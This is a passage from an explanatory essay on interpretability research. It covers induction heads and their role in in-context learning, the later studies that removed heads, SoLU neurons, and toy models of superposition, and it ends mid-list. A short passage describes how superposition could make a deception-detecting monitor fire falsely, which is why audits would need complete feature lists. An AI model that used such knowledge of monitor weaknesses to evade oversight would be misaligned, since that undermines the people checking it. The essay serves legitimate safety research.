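The timing didn't match any scheduled change in the training settings, and small models trained only on books went through the same phase change. Two sudden events are unlikely to coincide in so many models by accident, but they could have a common cause. The model may first learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would let induction heads form along with many other circuits. Olsson and colleagues considered this the most serious alternative for large models, which have more heads and so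 more room for other circuits.

The evidence was also coarser for the large models. The team had 200 saved copies of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one, mostly saved at doubling intervals, so the two events could have been further apart than they looked. Although over 75% of the final score appeared during the phase change, the mechanism behind that score could have changed later. The loss at token 50 keeps falling throughout training, so staying 0.4 nats below it probably becomes harder.

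### Making induction easier, and taking it away

A stronger test is to change something and see what happens. An induction head normally needs help from an earlier layer, because its keys must contain information about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that one layer was enough. In these "smeared key" models, each head uses a mixture of two keys:

new k_j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1)

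Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, k_(j−1) is the key at the position before it, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. In "Mr Dursley met Mrs Durs", a head with s near 0 has a key at "ley" that contains information about "urs". The current "urs" can then match that key without a previous-token head.

If induction heads caused the jump in the score, smeared keys should make the jump appear in one-layer models and come earlier in two-layer models. Both happened. If induction heads had been only one of several important causes, part of the improvement should have come early and the rest at the usual time. The experiment doesn't completely isolate induction heads, because smeared keys would help any head that needs to know which token came before. The team built these models only with one and two layers, and it graded the evidence for large models as weak.

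In the most direct experiment, the researchers removed individual heads' outputs from trained models while keeping the attention weights fixed, as in the 2021 experiment on pairs of heads. This method doesn't measure how a head affects where other heads attend, so a previous-token head may look unimportant even though induction heads depend on it.

In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues attribute this to tokens that can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the context. When removing a head damages the general knowledge, context becomes more useful and the difference between tokens 50 and 500 grows, so the score can rise even though the model has become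 worse.

In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also lowered the score, but the result was harder to interpret. Removing a head changes the input to later neurons and may break them even if the head had no meaningful part in what they do. Two heads may also do the same job, so removing either one has little effect.

There were no such experiments on the six larger models. The compute needed to remove every head in turn grows with the number of parameters to the power of about 1.33, so a model 1,000 times larger needs about 10,000 times as much. This is a serious gap, because the hypothesis was mainly meant to explain large models.

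### From small models to large ones

Instead, the team had examples from its 13-billion-parameter model of heads that passed the random-token test but also did more interesting things. When the model read the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the matching words in the earlier versions, even where the word order differed. It raised the logits of correct translations overall, though not in every case.

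Another head seemed to follow a rule that existed only in the text. The researchers wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the labels of earlier lines of the same type. The four types were equally common, so attention spread evenly over the labels would have put about 25% there. The head often did not attend to lines that shared a word but belonged to another type.

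These cases are striking, but Olsson and colleagues chose them as examples and called them anecdotal. They couldn't reverse engineer these heads, and a few tasks aren't enough to show how much of a model's in-context learning the heads account for. The larger models also had a few heads that attended like induction heads but lowered the logit of the token they attended to instead of raising it.

There was a theoretical reason to expect induction heads to match similar text as well as identical text. An induction head searches the earlier text for a case that resembles the present one and repeats what came next. Statisticians call this a nearest-neighbour method, and it generally improves with more cases. If earlier layers have already given an English word and its French translation similar vectors, the same calculation could match one with the other. Induction heads therefore very likely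 do some in-context learning wherever they exist, but this reasoning leaves open how much.

The argument is stronger for the two-layer attention-only model, where hardly any other mechanism could explain the jump in in-context learning. Simpler copying heads also exist in one-layer models, which never show that jump. Induction heads can also arise in more than one way. In GPT-2, the team saw signs of a circuit in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it.

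The last step was to extrapolate. Small and large models went through the same phase change, with about the same scores before and after it, so the simplest explanation was that they used the same mechanism. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
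| Induction heads do most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

This assessment seems fair, except perhaps for the bottom right-hand corner. "Medium" seems too high a rating for the claim that induction heads account for most of a large model's in-context learning, because nobody had tested it by removing heads from a large model.

Two outside researchers contributed replications, which Anthropic published with the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described how the team replaced a head's real attention with an idealised version in two-layer models. For the previous-token head, the idealised version recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. For the induction head, it recovered about 65%, plus another 10% when it could also match two tokens in a row. Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, found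 likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which other organisations had trained.

### What it meant for people who studied scaling

Circuits research had described parts of models without connecting them to the overall loss that scaling laws predict. The phase change was an event in the loss curve that researchers could explain with particular attention heads, at least in small models. Olsson and colleagues knew of no earlier case like it. They compared this kind of explanation to the way statistical physics explains the temperature and pressure of a gas by the motion of its particles.

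"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also suggested why one-layer transformers were an exception to the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had found that these models did not follow the same trend as deeper ones, and their lack of induction heads could well be the reason. For a company whose founders included both Kaplan and Olah, this was probably the best early sign that their two lines of research could inform each other.

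The scores after the phase change fitted less well. They were about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model was better at every position, but it had gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues thought the same 0.4 nats might be harder to gain from a lower starting loss. Yet GPT-3 had shown that larger models are much better at learning tasks from examples, so a score that is about the same for both models can't be measuring that ability very well.

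The paper also connects the phase change to safety. If abilities can appear suddenly, dangerous ones might too, and developers would have little time to prepare. Amodei and Olah had both hoped that interpretability would explain such jumps. But their example was arithmetic, which appears when models reach a certain size, whereas induction heads appear at a certain point during training in models of almost any size. The team also explained this jump after seeing it, rather than predicting it.

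In-context learning raises another concern, because a model's behaviour can change after training depending on what it reads. Some safety researchers had speculated that a model might contain a hidden optimisation process, called mesa-optimisation, and that in-context learning might be a sign of it. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of this. An induction head looks something up and copies it, which is much less worrying than a search for ways to achieve a goal. However, the researchers were confident only that small models worked this way, and the speculation was mainly about much more capable ones.

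### Why the heads form so suddenly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the sudden change in a simpler setting. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers to label handwritten characters. In each puzzle, the model sees two labelled characters and then a third that matches one of them, and it has to give the right label. The labels change at random from one puzzle to the next, so memorising them doesn't help.

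For a while the models guessed between the two labels and were right half the time. Then accuracy rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. To find out why the rise was so sudden, the researchers "clamped" parts of the circuit, meaning they supplied the correct result of some steps from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. They identified three parts the model has to learn: passing on information about the previous token, matching the current token against it, and copying the answer to the output. When they supplied any two, the model learned the third smoothly, so the sudden change came from having to learn all three together.

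To illustrate, suppose the model's success is the product of three numbers, a × b × c, each of which must grow from 0.1 to 1. At the start the product is 0.001, and doubling a adds only another 0.001. If b and c were already 1, doubling a would add 0.1, which is 100 times as much. Improving any one part therefore helps little until the others are fairly good, and then progress on each speeds up the rest. The numbers are invented, but Singh and colleagues used a similar model of three interacting parts.

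More kinds of character made the matching part harder to learn, more labels made the copying part harder to learn, and either increase delayed the phase change.

Their results show that removing heads one at a time can be misleading. The strongest induction head could solve about 98% of the puzzles by itself, but the model also solved about 98% without it, because weaker heads took over. Removing any other single head had almost no effect, so someone who relied on such removals could conclude that most of the induction heads did nothing. Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time, so they may have underestimated what induction heads do.

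*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the problem further, to a task in which 19 numbers describe everything the model learns. Three of them grew large during training, and together they form an induction head. The loss fell as they grew, and the head still formed without the other 16. At least in this setting, the induction head is enough to explain the fall in loss, without any wider ability to combine layers.

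But matching and copying is almost the only way to solve these tasks, while ordinary text can be predicted in many other ways. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) still describes it as unclear when and why the heads form in models trained on natural language.

### Removing heads from larger models

Other researchers have since done the experiments that Anthropic left out. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested two openly available models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They scored every head on repeated random tokens, then disabled the highest-scoring 1% or 3% by replacing each head's output with its average. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about 10 of 1,024 heads. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

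Unlike Olsson and colleagues, they measured how well the models learned tasks from examples. In one task, the examples labelled letter sequences with a repeating pattern, such as X H X H, "Foo" and random sequences "Bar". In another, the label depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Guessing would give 50%. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was:

| Task | All heads working | Without top 1% of induction heads | Without 1% of heads at random | Without top 3% of induction heads | Without 3% of heads at random |
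|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word categories | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

On the letter tasks, disabling 3% of the heads left the model hardly better than guessing. The effect was usually smaller in InternLM2-20B, but in the same direction.

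Crosbie and Shutova also tried ordinary language tasks, measuring how much better the model did with ten examples than with none. When the task was to judge whether a sentence was subjective, disabling the top 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B cut this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the model did worse with examples than without them. Hate speech detection in Llama-3-8B was an exception to the pattern.

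They then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens before. On the letter and word tasks, accuracy usually fell about as much as when they disabled the heads completely. This is good evidence that the heads matter because they do this matching. It also gives some support to the idea of loose matching, since the word task never repeated the exact pair of category words that the model had to label.

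*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an even clearer effect when models predict artificial sequences of tokens. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, and severely weakened one with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

### Heads that represent the task

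These results look like strong support for the original hypothesis, but Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which other researchers had discovered in the meantime. A function-vector head produces a vector that represents a task, such as "give the capital of this country". Adding that vector to a model's calculation lets the model do the task without useful examples.

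To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model examples with the answers shuffled, so that "France" might go with "Tokyo" and "Japan" with "Rome". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples. If the right answer became more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores overlapped little or not at all. But most of the strong induction heads also had fairly high function-vector scores, typically above those of 90 to 95% of all heads. An experiment that removes the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove some heads that represent the task.

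When the researchers removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, the models could still learn from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads did much more harm, and the difference grew with model size.

The ranking of the two types of head was largely reversed on the measure from 2022, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either type had no more effect than removing random heads, which doesn't fit well with Anthropic's results on small models. The two studies used different models and methods of removal, so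 it's hard to say which result is more typical.

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons for disagreeing with earlier research: a different measure, the overlap between the two types of head, and the small models others used. The last reason is only partly fair to Olsson and colleagues, who observed models of up to 13 billion parameters but removed heads only from small ones. The choice of measure matters most, as Yin and Steinhardt also concluded.

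It doesn't fully explain the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also counted correct answers. They did not spare function-vector heads, so some of the damage may have come from those. Their tasks also differed in that the correct label always came from a small set and had usually appeared in the examples, so a head could find a similar case and copy its label. Copying doesn't work for "Japan: Tokyo" if Tokyo isn't in the text. Induction heads could easily be important for tasks where the answer can be copied and much less important where it can't.

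### Training models to copy less, or more

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by changing what models learned. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. They trained one normally, but for the other they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. The second model still received those tokens as input, but training did not reward it for copying them. They called this method HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

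They then tested both models on 34 tasks that normally require new answers, such as translating a word. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear in the examples by chance. In a second version of the tasks, the researchers removed examples that contained the right answer.

| Test | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, early in training | 93.7% | 13.3% |
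| 34 tasks, usual examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 34 tasks, correct answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model was far worse than the ordinary model at copying but about as good at the other tasks, and better when copying couldn't help. It learned these other tasks at about the same point in training as the ordinary model, without the usual phase change. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random left copying almost intact, at 93.5%, so the smaller amount of training didn't cause the drop in copying.

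On three tasks with whole sentences, the ordinary model's accuracy was 39.2% and the HAPAX model's was 9.4%. When no example contained the answer, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 4.7% and the HAPAX model's rose to 18.1%, so much of the ordinary model's apparent skill had been copying.

Şahin and colleagues also calculated the difference between the losses at tokens 50 and 500. In the ordinary model this difference rose suddenly, as in 2022, but in the HAPAX model it got worse during training. When they counted only texts in which induction could predict neither token, the sudden rise disappeared from the ordinary model too. This is the most damaging result for the broad reading of the 2022 paper, because it means the difference measured mainly copying, so induction heads were bound to explain most of it.

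The experiment has limits. Accuracy was low for both models, and the main comparison used one training run of each, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. The HAPAX model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker than usual, so a model may need a few of them to learn tasks from examples.

Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction is a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism of function-vector heads. In the models whose training they could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads at around 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. The HAPAX results make the stepping-stone hypothesis less likely, at least if it requires a large, sudden wave of induction heads, since function-vector heads formed without one.

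In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the reverse and gave models more to copy. They mixed short random sequences, each repeated once, into the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. Induction heads became more active, but the models did not consistently get better at learning from examples. Among the billion-parameter models, the one trained only on natural text did best on tasks that required inferring a simple rule.

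However, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer still hurt performance more than removing random heads, and it hurt most in the models trained only on natural text. The extra copying practice seems to have spread the same work over more heads without adding anything useful. So induction heads do help ordinary models learn from their context, even if having more of them doesn't help further.

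### Which part of the claim stands?

The claim that induction heads are a standard part of transformers has held up well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight of its small open models, with scores between 0.87 and 0.98, where a random head would score about 0.01. This is much better evidence for the universality claim than Olah's team had in 2020.

Induction heads' role in copying is also well established, although they don't do it alone. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the top induction head clearly harmed copying in three of the models but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did at least as much damage, but the comparison is uneven because an MLP layer is a far larger part of a model than one head. Models form fewer induction heads when they have another way to copy. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*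 (2026), models with a built-in copying component had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size.

The full claim, that induction heads do most of the in-context learning, still holds for small attention-only models on the measure that Olsson and colleagues chose. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites the removal experiments as causal evidence for the attention-only model. In large models, induction heads probably explain the phase change and a good part of the later improvement in loss, because ordinary text repeats itself so much.

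The idea that induction heads are also the main way large models learn new tasks from examples now looks wrong for tasks whose answers aren't in the text. Olsson and colleagues never claimed to have shown this. They said they were measuring something broader than few-shot learning, and offered the translation and pattern-matching heads only as a reason to find the wider hypothesis plausible. Those heads may still do what the paper describes, but models evidently have other ways to produce "Tokyo" when given "Japan".

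## Why did most neurons resist interpretation?

Researchers could study induction heads without understanding any neurons, because induction heads are attention heads. But most of a transformer's parameters are in its MLP layers. Anthropic's researchers had made little progress with the neurons in these layers because many were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

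Polysemantic neurons hinder all circuit analysis in these layers. The weight between two neurons means little unless researchers know what both neurons represent, just as a line of code means little to someone who doesn't know what its variables hold.

Anthropic published two papers on the problem in 2022. In the first, its researchers changed the transformer so that more of its neurons could be interpreted. In the second, they built tiny networks to find out why neurons mix features.

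### An activation function that makes neurons compete

An activation function turns a neuron's weighted sum into its level of activity. Transformers usually apply it to each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a function that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of weighted sums for the whole layer, and softmax is the calculation that also turns logits into probabilities. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature carried by a single neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but if it is spread evenly over four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), each value shrinks to a quarter. Training should therefore favour models in which features have their own neurons.

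To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, the team compared ordinary models with SoLU models at five sizes, looking at 60 neurons from each. Elhage, Hume and Dario Amodei carried out this analysis. The evaluators, who didn't know which model a neuron came from, spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it. They marked the neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

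| Size of model | Interpretable neurons, ordinary model | Interpretable neurons, SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

The improvement in the smaller models is too large and consistent to be luck. In the largest model, however, the percentages correspond to 20 and 25 neurons out of 60, and a difference of five could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the benefit shrank, but suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people are less likely to recognise in two minutes. They also concluded that researchers should test such ideas on the largest models available, which illustrates Olah's argument about access better than anything in the 2021 paper.

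Results from the ordinary models didn't support Olah's expectation that better models would be easier to understand. By this rough measure, the neurons of a 50-billion-parameter model were no easier to interpret than those of a one-layer model.

SoLU helped the team find out what MLP neurons do. In a one-layer model, researchers can calculate directly how a neuron changes the logits. One neuron was active on base64 text, which encodes data as letters and digits, and made more base64 likely to follow. In larger models, early neurons often turned tokens into meaningful units. One responded to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans. A neuron in the middle layers responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. Many late neurons turned words back into tokens. One helped to write "stragglers" by predicting "rag" after "st".

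### The features that SoLU hid

With SoLU alone, models performed only about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The team fixed this by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the layer's output, after SoLU. The models then performed about as well as ordinary ones of the same size.

Unfortunately, the added layer normalisation could also undo part of SoLU's effect. When features are spread over many neurons, SoLU can shrink all the activations in a layer, and normalisation can then enlarge them again. One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that pattern. After normalisation, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. He knew which examples were which, so he may have been biased, but he considered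 the effect striking.

SoLU had probably made some features clearer while hiding others among weak activations. A neuron can respond to one thing when it is very active and to many things when it is less active, so anyone who looked only at strong activations might mistakenly think they understood the whole layer. That would be dangerous in a safety audit. The evaluators had looked only at strong activations, and Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying that they had become more pessimistic about the measure.

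Performance fell when features could no longer share neurons easily and recovered when they could. The team saw this as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition, the idea from *Zoom In* that networks store more features than they have dimensions. Superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe in neurons.

### Five features in two dimensions

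It is hard to test for superposition in a language model because nobody knows what its true features are. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore invented the features themselves. They trained a small network to squeeze these features into too few dimensions and then recover them:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b) = ReLU(W^T W x + b)

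The input x lists the values of n features, and the matrix W compresses it into h, a shorter list of m numbers. The transpose, W^T, expands h back to n numbers. The network then adds b, a bias for each feature, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i.

The training loss is

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i, so errors on important features cost more. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. High sparsity is probably realistic for language, since most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a description of music.

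Without the ReLU, such a network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the number of features it stores depends heavily on sparsity. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained the network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

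A worked example shows how this is possible. Suppose the five directions form a regular pentagon, each with a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447. An active feature with a value of 1 adds 1.447 to its own output, 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447 to each neighbour's, and 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171 to the outputs of the two features on the far side. The network then adds the bias and applies the ReLU:

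| Direction of feature | Only 0° active: sum | Output | 0° and 144° active: sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 | 1 | 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.447 − 0.447 = 0 | 0 | 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447 | 0.447 |
| 144° | −1.171 − 0.447 = −1.618 | 0 | −1.171 + 1.447 − 0.447 = −0.171 | 0 |
| 216° | −1.171 − 0.447 = −1.618 | 0 | −1.171 + 0.447 − 0.447 = −1.171 | 0 |
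| 288° | 0.447 − 0.447 = 0 | 0 | 0.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −1.171 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers all five values exactly from only two numbers. When two features 144° apart are active, both vanish, and the feature between them, which is absent, reads 0.447. Two active neighbours do less damage, as each reads 1.447 instead of 1. (I chose the length and bias to suit features with a value of exactly 1. With the same settings, an active feature of 0.5 reads only 0.28, so a trained network has to compromise.)

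Whether the pentagon is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose all five are equally important, and each is independently either 0 or 1. The alternative is to store two features perfectly and always guess the average for the other three. The expected losses are:

| Chance that each feature is active | Chance that two or more are active | Loss if three features are dropped | Loss with the pentagon |
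|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 2.3% | 0.14 | 0.030 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.030 | 0.0013 |

When each feature appears 50% of the time, the features interfere so often that the network has a lower loss if it drops three of them. At 1%, the pentagon's loss is about 23 times lower than the loss from dropping three. A dropped feature adds error every time it appears, but overlapping features add error here only when two appear together, and the chance of that is roughly proportional to the square of their frequency.

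### Sharp boundaries and regular shapes

For a network without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues wrote the loss approximately as the sum of two terms:

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j (W_i · W_j)²

One term in the loss falls as the network represents more features. The other, interference, grows as the features' directions overlap. A ReLU removes negative interference whenever only one feature is active, which is why networks often begin to share dimensions by arranging features in opposite pairs.

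The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature as +1 and the other as −1, and it makes mistakes only when both are active and cancel out. Shi, Li and colleagues calculate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that if each feature is active with probability p, this arrangement has an expected loss of 2p², compared with p for storing one feature and always reading the other as absent. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower loss when p is below one half, and the loss is 50 times lower at p = 1%. The network needs a nonlinearity to do this, because no linear method of reading the dimension can explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

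The relative importance of the features matters too. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, dropping it gives a loss of 0.1p and sharing gives a loss of 1.1p², so sharing is better only when p is below about 9%. Elhage and colleagues varied both importance and sparsity in their own version of this experiment, and the trained networks changed strategy abruptly at fairly clear boundaries. This was some reason for hope, because it implied that superposition disappears completely under some conditions instead of just becoming weaker.

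They then gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure how much space each feature had, they defined its dimensionality:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. A feature that overlaps with no others has a dimensionality of 1, and one that the network ignores has 0. The researchers expected a smooth range in between, but the values clustered at a few fractions. Each matches a regular shape, and equals its number of dimensions divided by its number of features:

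| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves as they repel one another. Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to their model. Later research supports that suspicion. According to Shi and colleagues, a similar model with a different loss forms large blocks of overlapping features instead of small shapes, and correlated features can form clusters and cycles. The finding that rare features share space is much more likely than the pentagons to apply to language models.

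### From shared dimensions to polysemantic neurons

The toy model described so far has no neurons in its compressed layer. Rotating the pentagon and adjusting the weights to match would leave every output the same, so neither of the two dimensions has any special meaning. To explain polysemantic neurons, Elhage and colleagues had to put an activation function in the middle of the network and give the network something to compute.

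The team trained a network to compute absolute values. Two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with 40 neurons can therefore handle 20 features separately, but the team gave it 100. When features were common, each neuron handled one feature and the network ignored most of the others. As features became rarer, a few neurons each handled several unimportant features, and once they were rare enough, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

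The stages in between looked a lot like real networks. Clear and polysemantic neurons existed side by side, and many had one main feature and several weaker ones, much like the "left" and "right" neuron. The experiment also showed that a network can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a real network might be a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

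Overlap also makes the toy networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network go wrong. Suppose the feature at 0° in the pentagon has a value of 1, and an attacker adds 0.1 to each of the two features on the far side. The output for the first feature falls from 1 to about 0.77, although its true value hasn't changed. If each feature had its own dimension, the attack would not affect this output.

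In the experiments, vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training networks to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks 80% as large as the input. The researchers were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks, because there are good explanations that don't involve it.

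### Why safety might require a complete list

A partial search of a model can find a dangerous feature but can't rule one out. Elhage and colleagues argued that to rule one out, researchers would have to be able to list every feature in the model.

Listing the features is straightforward in principle without superposition, because each feature has its own neuron. Superposition makes it harder, because a feature can lie along almost any direction and nobody knows how many features there are. Researchers who do know every feature's direction can probably "unfold" a layer's activity into that of a larger layer where no features overlap. Elhage and colleagues therefore treated listing the features and solving superposition as the same problem.

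Superposition can also spoil much simpler safety checks. Suppose a monitor compares a model's activity with the direction for deception and raises an alarm when they are similar. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.31, where 1 means identical, even though their features are unrelated. The monitor could therefore raise a false alarm when a harmless neighbouring feature is active.

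A complete list of a model's features would still not prove that the model is safe. Any model that represents human behavior well will probably have features for deception, since it has to process deception in novels and news reports. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote, and thought researchers might instead show that such features play no part in particular circuits. That would require understanding the connections between features, which superposition also complicates. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) called "interference weights" a central obstacle to understanding a model's circuits in general, rather than on a single example.

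It is also unclear what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and mostly used the third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. Nobody can check this for a real language model without building the larger network. It is hard to see how researchers could be sure that a list of features was complete without knowing exactly what counts as one.

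### Three ways out

The first option was to build models without superposition, as SoLU had attempted. In the toy models, penalizing the total activity of the compressed layer is enough to do this, but it raises the loss. For a language model, the increase could be large. Such models store facts about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's own authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one token in a million. If each such feature needed its own neuron, a model would need vastly more neurons or would have to represent far fewer features.

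However, computation is a more basic limit than the number of neurons. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, so they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation, and Elhage and colleagues expected them to have less superposition. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn described work with Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger. They had given a toy model plenty of neurons and changed its training, and they got neurons with one feature each. In some cases, the model apparently performed just as well.

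The second option was to leave the model alone and work out the feature directions afterwards. This can't make the model worse, but nobody knows how many directions to look for, and the model wasn't trained to keep them separate. The calculation is also enormous. Elhage and colleagues imagined using a table with millions of neurons and billions of tokens, and perhaps looking for a thousand times as many features as neurons.

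The third option was to combine the two by reducing superposition somewhat and then decoding the rest. The researchers argued that a small reduction should barely increase the loss, because if training has settled on the amount of superposition that minimises the loss, the loss curve is flat at that point.

Before the toy models, Anthropic's researchers had thought it would be easier to avoid superposition during training than to deal with it later. A year after the toy models, they were trying to deal with it later. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* credits the toy models with prompting this line of research.

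### Is superposition the right explanation for language models?

The toy results are solid. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic ones, as did several independent researchers, and Elhage and colleagues published the replicators' comments with the paper. How much the results reveal about large models remains uncertain. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the toy model as a setting designed to encourage superposition. The toy model proves that superposition can happen, but is weak evidence of how often it does.

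*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general argument. If there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several features. This is true, but applying it to language models assumes that they have more features than neurons.

Elhage and colleagues pointed to suggestive patterns in real networks. The image classifier InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and therefore rarer. In language models, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. If that layer distinguishes the meanings of a token such as "die" in different languages, its features would be very rare, and the toy model would predict that many of them share neurons. But these explanations came after the observations, and other theories might fit the same observations.

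There are at least three other ways to get a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things:

- The features may not overlap at all. Two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons, as Shi and colleagues illustrate. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the network has a full dimension for each.
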